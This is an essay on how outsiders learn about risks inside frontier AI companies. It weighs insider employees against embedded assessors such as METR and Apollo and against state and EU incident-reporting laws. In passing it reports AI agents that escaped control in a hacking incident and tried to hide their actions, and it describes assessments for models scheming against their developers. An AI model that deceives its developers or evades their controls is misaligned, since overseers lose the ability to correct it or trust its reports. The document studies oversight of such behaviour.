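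Even a modest reaction by the company could cancel the benefit of extra insiders. Suppose 50 insiders each have a 2% chance of getting a warning out, so the chance of at least one warning is 64%. Ten more people join to keep watch, which raises it to 70%. If the company notices and tightens its rules, cutting each person's chance to 1.5%, the chance of at least one warning falls to 60%. Outsiders are worse off than before the ten joined if each person's chance falls below about 1.7%.

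Companies would keep many secrets even if nobody made the visibility argument, though, because they also fear competitors and spies. They would also find it hard to exclude worried people in general, because those people include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, who both signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by AI company employees. A company could more easily avoid applicants with friends at safety nonprofits, which would leave it with plenty of worried staff but fewer who knew anyone outside to tell.

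### Taking a job in order to inform others

Staff can avoid much of this suspicion by agreeing openly with the company on what they may share. Carlsmith negotiated his terms before he started, and Korbak's employer assigned him to talk to METR. Colleagues can then speak freely because they know what the employee might pass on, and the employee can keep sharing for years. But the company then decides what outsiders hear, and Korbak's dismissal suggests that even an official contact should get the limits in writing.

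Someone who joins intending to pass on secrets without permission signs a confidentiality agreement they plan to break, and colleagues tell them things in the mistaken belief that they will keep them confidential. If the company catches them, it has reason to suspect every other employee with similar worries, including those who kept their word.

The best defence of signing a contract while planning to leak is that the companies are risking everyone's lives without asking. If there really is a 10% chance that AI kills everybody within a decade, a broken contract is trivial by comparison. But this mainly justifies revealing a grave danger after finding one, which someone who signed in good faith can also do. It is a weaker excuse for planning to leak before knowing whether there is anything to reveal. Much of what a secret informant learned, such as training methods, might also help competitors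 more than it helped safety.

An applicant does not deceive an employer just by being willing to make the kind of report that California law protects. A rough test is whether the applicant could describe the plan in the job interview. It would be awkward to say "I would go to the attorney general if you lied to the public about a catastrophic risk," but an honest company has little reason to object. A company would reject an applicant who said they would tell friends what it was training.

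Most people drawn to the visibility argument probably have something milder in mind, such as telling a friend how worried they are. Whether this is honest depends largely on what the employer has said about such conversations. An employee who isn't sure can ask, though even asking might feel risky at OpenAI after October 2026.

### The argument over leaving

Bengio published his letter in October 2026, a week after the dismissals, and addressed it to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He grants that insiders have "vastly more information and resources" than the public, which he counts as a real reason to stay. But he values the information as something staff can use to do good, and he doesn't think their safety work is slowing a dangerous race enough. He also rejects the companies' arguments for racing, that China must not build the technology first and that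 only they would use it morally. In his view, no country or company is ready to build AI safely.

Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded that is trying to build AI that won't scheme against people. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. His recruiting doesn't make his argument wrong, but someone who left OpenAI for LawZero would no longer see what OpenAI was building. Outsiders would gain a safety researcher but lose a possible source of information.

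Joe Benton's departure challenges the visibility argument more directly, because he left partly to give the public a better view. He quit Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. Benton thinks merely holding AI progress at its present pace could be a win, and that people can build the technical means to do it. But he doubts politicians will find the will while the frontier is "invisible to everyone outside the companies". He wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report near-misses as well as accidents, and submit to independent checks.

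"Invisible" is an exaggeration, since outsiders heard about Anthropic's Mythos model within six weeks of its first internal use. Still, Benton had worked alongside many worried people at a company that publishes more than most, and he evidently didn't think their presence was keeping the public informed. That counts against relying on ordinary employees to do so, though an investigator from METR still needs people inside who will explain what the records mean.

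David Robinson's main reason for leaving OpenAI was influence. He felt he should have stayed and fought to change the culture, but the company's pace made this nearly impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

The people who stayed mostly gave their reasons when Coxon resigned, a month before Bengio's letter. Hubinger said Anthropic was "trying its best", Financial Express reported. Employees told the New York Times that staff at several companies were organizing through encrypted chats and private dinners, and that some were urging executives to pause development. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group that wants to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She encouraged those who remained to think about "how to use your leverage in staying".

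This is a case for influence, and it may be a good one, but it is less encouraging about visibility. After Coxon's post, one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that it was "what we've all been saying", and another wrote that Coxon had taken the group chat public, according to The Irish Times. Many people at the company had apparently shared his fears for some time, but the public didn't realize how common those fears were until a resignation made it clear. Current staff such as Julie Steele at OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch at Google DeepMind then also spoke out under their own names.

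### Who remains after the worried people go?

If the most worried employees follow Bengio's advice, those left behind will be less worried on average. Something like this happened at OpenAI in 2024, where around half of the safety-focused staff had left within a few months by August, Fortune (2024) reported. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the communications and lobbying staff had more and more say over what was fit to publish. It is hard to tell how much of this the departures caused, since the same changes may have driven people out.

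Suppose a company has 30 worried staff who each have a 2% chance of getting a warning out. If half of them leave, the chance of at least one warning falls from 45% to 26%. The real drop would probably be larger, because people who care enough to resign are more likely to speak up. Those who stay might also find it harder to object in meetings, with fewer colleagues to agree with them.

But companies can replace the people they lose. OpenAI still had worried staff two years later, including the three it fired and many who signed the July statement. So mass departures seem most dangerous when something important happens before the replacements arrive, or when the company decides not to hire any. That risk supports Shlegeris's advice to stay where there are very few safety staff.

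### When leaving tells outsiders more than staying

Resigning gives an employee one good opportunity to be heard but ends their access. Someone with a 1% chance per month of being able to give an important warning gives up an 11% chance over the next year by leaving. Their knowledge also goes out of date. If Shlegeris is right that inside information is worth about 2.5 months, a former employee will soon know little more about new models than he does. Their knowledge of how the company's leaders behave should last longer.

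A former employee can still help outsiders understand information they already have. After leaving, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with people at other companies, safety researchers and journalists. He also explained in an open letter why it mattered that OpenAI had started publishing its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. Companies guard these figures very closely, and he thought outsiders might not realize why it was significant that one had published them. Anthropic staff may well have understood this too, but he was free to discuss it publicly and at length.

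Outsiders therefore learn most from a departure when the employee has a lot to say that isn't confidential and can't say it from inside. They lose little when the person leaving is an engineer who never sees unreleased models and would need permission to criticize the company. They lose much more if the researcher who runs the safety tests on the next model leaves, especially if that researcher could have written up the results or explained them to an assessor. That researcher should probably stay unless the company stops them from sharing anything that matters.

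Outsiders also learn more from a resignation if the person prepares for it. In the discussion of *Ten people on the inside*, a former OpenAI employee said the company's safety policies weren't why he left. If they had been, he said, he would have first checked what security measures the company had and made specific objections internally. *Ten people on the inside* is mostly about influence, but this is good advice for informing outsiders too. An employee who can legally say "I asked for this test in June and the company refused" gives an official more useful information than one who says "I no longer trust them".

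The response to a resignation also depends on who stays. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety since 2023, and said it differed from the others partly because of public support from Hubinger, who had stayed at the company.

Employees who can't decide have some reason to wait, because they can leave later but may not be able to return. But their views may drift in the meantime, and by then they may have more equity to lose by leaving. Carlsmith says that if he concludes going to Anthropic was a mistake, he hopes simply to admit it and leave. Employees could make this easier by writing down beforehand what would count as a mistake and giving the list to a friend outside the company who will notice if they start explaining those things away.

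## Can outside assessors and reporting laws do the same job?

Current employees of an AI company can see its newest models but usually can't describe them in public, while former employees can speak a little more freely but see nothing new. Embedded assessors might avoid this problem. They work inside the company with access close to an employee's, but they belong to an independent organization and their job is to report what they find. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit some in autumn 2026. Governments have also begun to require companies to report certain dangers. If either arrangement works well, outsiders will depend less on worried staff.

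### Six people at Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the announcement, which describes the access as on a par with that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff can tell the six whatever they would tell a colleague working on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

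Anthropic withholds architecture details from assessors because they may also work for other companies. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic says it generally tries to share these details, after internal approval, when the stakes really justify it. This is better than refusing outright, but the assessors would have to know enough to ask. Anthropic has also separated the six assessors from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects can't see the same information.

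METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that the two sides defined in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted text. That right could be valuable, because an official who reads that METR considers a redaction unjustified at least knows which passage to ask the company about.

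So far only METR has these terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of assessor:

- In the lowest tier, assessors carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
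- In the middle tier, they get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.
- In the top tier, they have similar publication rights and access like an employee's.

Anthropic compares the top tier to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It admits the comparison is imperfect, and the biggest difference is probably that a bank can't remove its examiners.

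The companies did not offer such terms from the start. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had only recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had published its own proposal, asking for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access.

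### OpenAI's narrower agreements

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give assessors "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations, whose terms thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length:

- Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will assess whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, whether they have tried to, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
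- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire, a company that studies what goes on inside models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them.

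The assessors publish their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. In Apollo's case, OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo's terms are much stricter about what it hears from employees. It can't publish anything based on conversations with them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This makes the assessors much less useful to a worried employee. Someone who wanted to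 mention a failed test quietly would first have to let OpenAI know they wanted to talk, only weeks after it fired three researchers in a dispute over contact with outsiders.

Sydney Von Arx, whose group helped uncover OpenAI's earlier incidents, told the broadcaster that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments. It also said assessors could ask to speak to other employees.

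The agreement with METR is also narrower than METR wanted, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often gets to approve who is on the research teams and which staff they talk to. (The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI.) thezvi was glad that the assessments were happening and that good people were involved, but pointed out that none of them would check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, recalled that in his last week at OpenAI, outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already promised so much more.

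OpenAI did not arrange these assessments entirely on its own initiative. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that they support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. That commitment makes it somewhat harder for OpenAI to drop the assessments entirely, but seems to leave it a lot of room to decide how deep they go.

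### What assessors have told the public

Most of what assessors have published so far comes from earlier arrangements with less access. For a month in February and March 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including the reasoning those models write out before answering. METR also said that no company had redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. No employee could have compared the four competitors this way, because none would have had access to the other three.

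METR has also repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. For a review in May, it saw a draft of the company's internal review and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public report, and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It concluded that the report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. An outside reviewer could therefore get a company to correct its account even without the power to order changes.

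The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was much smaller. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, under older terms that let the company veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed only minor wording and some details of method in response to its comments. Reviewers who see only a company's own report can spot weak arguments in it, but they have little chance of finding incidents the company left out.

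In November, METR published something much closer to what people hope safety-minded insiders will reveal. From mid-August to late October, its researchers studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speedup came from Anthropic using its own AI for research. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

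The public also learned about unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR described three, which had finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. Staff who used the most capable one reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Such self-reports are often inflated, but the reported figure had doubled within a few months.

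An ordinary employee could have noticed much of this but would have risked their job by leaking it. METR published the figures with the company's consent and had enough data to support them.

The numbers also seem to have convinced people who weren't convinced by earlier warnings. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that even Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. thezvi found it odd that so many were surprised, because people at the companies had been shouting about short timelines for months. The complaint is fair, but outsiders had no good way to tell how much of this rested on evidence until METR gave them one.

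Others could then use the figures against the company. Anthropic said in August that its July models had not crossed its early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic also decided that Mythos 5.2, which it released four days after METR's review, didn't cross the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi used METR's estimate to argue that Anthropic could not say so with any confidence.

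One problem with this success is that the public did not learn until November that a threshold might have been crossed in July. By then Anthropic had finished training two more models.

Readers also have to take much of the report on trust. METR said the public version of Anthropic's August report "overall understates" the acceleration, but redactions limited how precisely it could say by how much, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic also redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including the majority of the evidence METR found most convincing. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admits "We redacted a lot" and accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that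 the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other companies how to go faster. This worry is reasonable and will become more so as AI research speeds up, so future reports may well contain even less evidence.

McCandlish added that this study was separate from the work of the six embedded assessors and had begun well before they arrived. If METR could learn this much under the earlier terms, the six may learn considerably more.

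### What companies have to report by law

Reporting laws bind even companies that refuse outside assessors. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law exempts these reports from public records requests, so the public can't see them. From 2027, the office must publish an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies.

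The law defines these incidents narrowly. It covers deaths and injuries that result from a stolen model or a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face hack injured nobody. OpenAI might have had to report it as deception because the agents tried to hide what they had done, but its lawyers could easily have argued that it didn't qualify.

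SB 53 also requires the largest developers to send the same office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set themselves. In principle, a state official could learn about a dangerous model that no customer has used. But the company writes both the assessment and the summary, and these are confidential too.

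The same companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, but they decide what to promise in it. In thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, Anthropic could use a risky model internally without breaking any promise that California enforces.

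New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article by The Paypers, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The 72-hour deadline is a big improvement on 15 days, but the public will still depend on what the office chooses to pass on.

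Illinois goes further in one respect. Its law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Someone outside the company will then examine its records whether or not the company agrees. But the auditor gets the information only once a year, and outsiders will benefit only to the extent that they can read the findings. At the rate METR measured, a company makes about as much progress between audits as it used to make in two years.

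The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents to its AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice that most leading companies signed sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The Commission generally has to keep what it receives confidential.

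It isn't clear how much of a company's research these powers cover. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption covers the kind of testing in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents got loose, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. By then the incidents had been public for months, so the Commission was responding to what outsiders already knew.

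The public can also learn from government lawsuits. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and said the Hugging Face hack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, ITPro reported. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents it would never have shown an assessor, but lawsuits usually take years.

### Three ways of seeing inside

| | Embedded assessors | Reports required by law | Safety-minded employees |
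|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Wide at Anthropic, narrow at OpenAI; architecture is mostly closed at Anthropic | What the law asks for, as the company describes it | Depends on the job; may include architecture |
| Independence | The company chooses them and can end the arrangement | The company writes the report but risks a fine if it lies | The company pays them, often partly in shares |
| Freedom to publish | Findings, after redactions | Mostly confidential, apart from safety frameworks | Opinions, but few facts without permission |
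| Continuity | As long as the company consents; weeks or months at OpenAI | As long as the law stands | Often years, unless they leave or lose their job |
| Reach across companies | METR has covered four at once | Every developer above the size limit | One |

Assessors do best on publication and worst on security of tenure. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free use of their models. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its list of updates, so it can risk annoying a company. But if every company stopped inviting it, it would have little to assess.

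Reporting laws require a company to file reports even if it dislikes what officials do with them. They also apply to companies that would never invite an assessor. xAI, for example, was not one of the four companies in METR's report. But a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident doesn't help while nobody there has noticed it, as in the first week of the Hugging Face hack.

Employees are the least able to publish, but only they can be present when something happens. If a company decides to skip a test, employees in the meeting know immediately, while an assessor may not know and a regulator will hear about it only if a law requires the company to report it.

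Corporate fraud allows a rough comparison of these sources because all of them exist there. Large American companies have had compulsory audits and a powerful regulator for decades, yet employees exposed as many of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied as auditors and the SEC combined. The count leaves out frauds that audits prevented, and prevention may be most of the value of audits, but audits and disclosure laws still did not make employees unnecessary.

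### Half a billion transcripts

Many security experts welcomed Anthropic's announcement, but in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the six to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents, and thinks the gaps will be in whatever they don't have time to reach. He notes that large banks get whole teams of examiners and have had decades to work out the process.

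The numbers support him. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for hacking incidents, and its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the first scan picked out 9.2 million for closer review. If six people each read one transcript a minute for eight hours every working day, they would need about 670 years to read all 481 million and almost 13 years to read the 9.2 million.

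Outside assessors would have AI agents do most of the reading, as Anthropic did. METR and Greenblatt also did this when they investigated the Hugging Face hack, with only six days on site. Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt's complaint that the agents' analysis was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The agents may also be models made by the company under investigation, which is awkward when assessors are trying to find out whether such models can be trusted. The agents' analysis should get better as models improve, but the agents will also have more to read.

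Another objection is that companies choose both the assessors and what to show them. A company might prefer a friendly assessor, or a competent one limited to a narrow question. The OpenAI agreements look more like the second kind, since few people doubt the competence of METR or Apollo. Goodfire is harder to judge, because thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Thezvi thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work.

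Even a candid company could mislead outsiders by leaving out one thing. Thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* is moderately positive about Anthropic's August report. Anthropic disclosed a lot of alarming information that it didn't have to, and thezvi was reassured "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers can't check that presumption by studying the report's 186 pages more carefully.

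The companies also have a reason to limit access, because every extra person who knows a secret is another way for it to get out. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models earlier in the year and later probed its systems. It believes they got no sensitive information. But the incident may make companies more reluctant to share their architecture, and it may encourage people who want to steal from AI companies to try a nonprofit that might be an easier target.

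### Why assessors need people to talk to

Employees can help answer the first of these objections by telling assessors where to look. Suppose a company has 200 research projects and six assessors can study 20 of them properly in a year. If one project has a serious hidden problem and the assessors choose at random, they have a 10% chance of studying it. If an employee narrows it down to 40 projects, the chance rises to 50%. The employee doesn't have to understand the problem or prove anything. Von Arx said assessors have to be able to interview employees because "they help you find your blind spots."

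METR's November report already depended on help from Anthropic's staff, since it drew on interviews and informal polls of them. The employees who found Anthropic's fourth hacking incident were assembling transcripts for METR, not blowing the whistle, and they may not have been especially worried about AI. But assessors will probably get better answers from staff who understand why a question matters and volunteer what they weren't asked.

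Insiders can also notice when an assessor has received false or incomplete information. An employee who ran a safety test will recognize a misleading description of it, whereas the assessors may never have heard of the version that failed. At Anthropic, that employee can tell the assessors in person.

An on-site assessor also makes worried staff much more likely to get a warning out as a group, though it doesn't always make an additional employee more useful. If ten worried staff each have a 1% chance of getting a warning to outsiders, together they have about a 10% chance. If the assessor raises each person's chance to 5%, because the conversation is allowed and nobody has to risk their career, the group's chance rises to 40%. An eleventh person would then add 3.0 percentage points instead of 0.9. At a company with 50 worried staff, the group's chance would rise from 39% to 92%, but a fifty-first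 person would add slightly less than without the assessor.

However, this works only if employees dare to talk, and Korbak's dismissal probably discouraged them. California's law might not protect employees who confide in an assessor such as METR, because METR is neither a public authority nor a colleague. They depend mainly on the company's permission. A legislature could fix this fairly easily by protecting employees who give honest answers to an assessor the company has let in.

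Staff and outside assessors could also help each other uncover a secret project that excluded them both. An engineer who noticed that computing power was missing could tell an assessor, who could ask the executives where it went. Without the tip, the assessor wouldn't know to ask, and the engineer has no standing to demand an answer.

Assessors can also lose their access when it matters most. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks. If a company decided not to renew an agreement because a new model had alarmed its own researchers, outsiders would see only that a pilot programme had ended, while employees would still be there and might know why.
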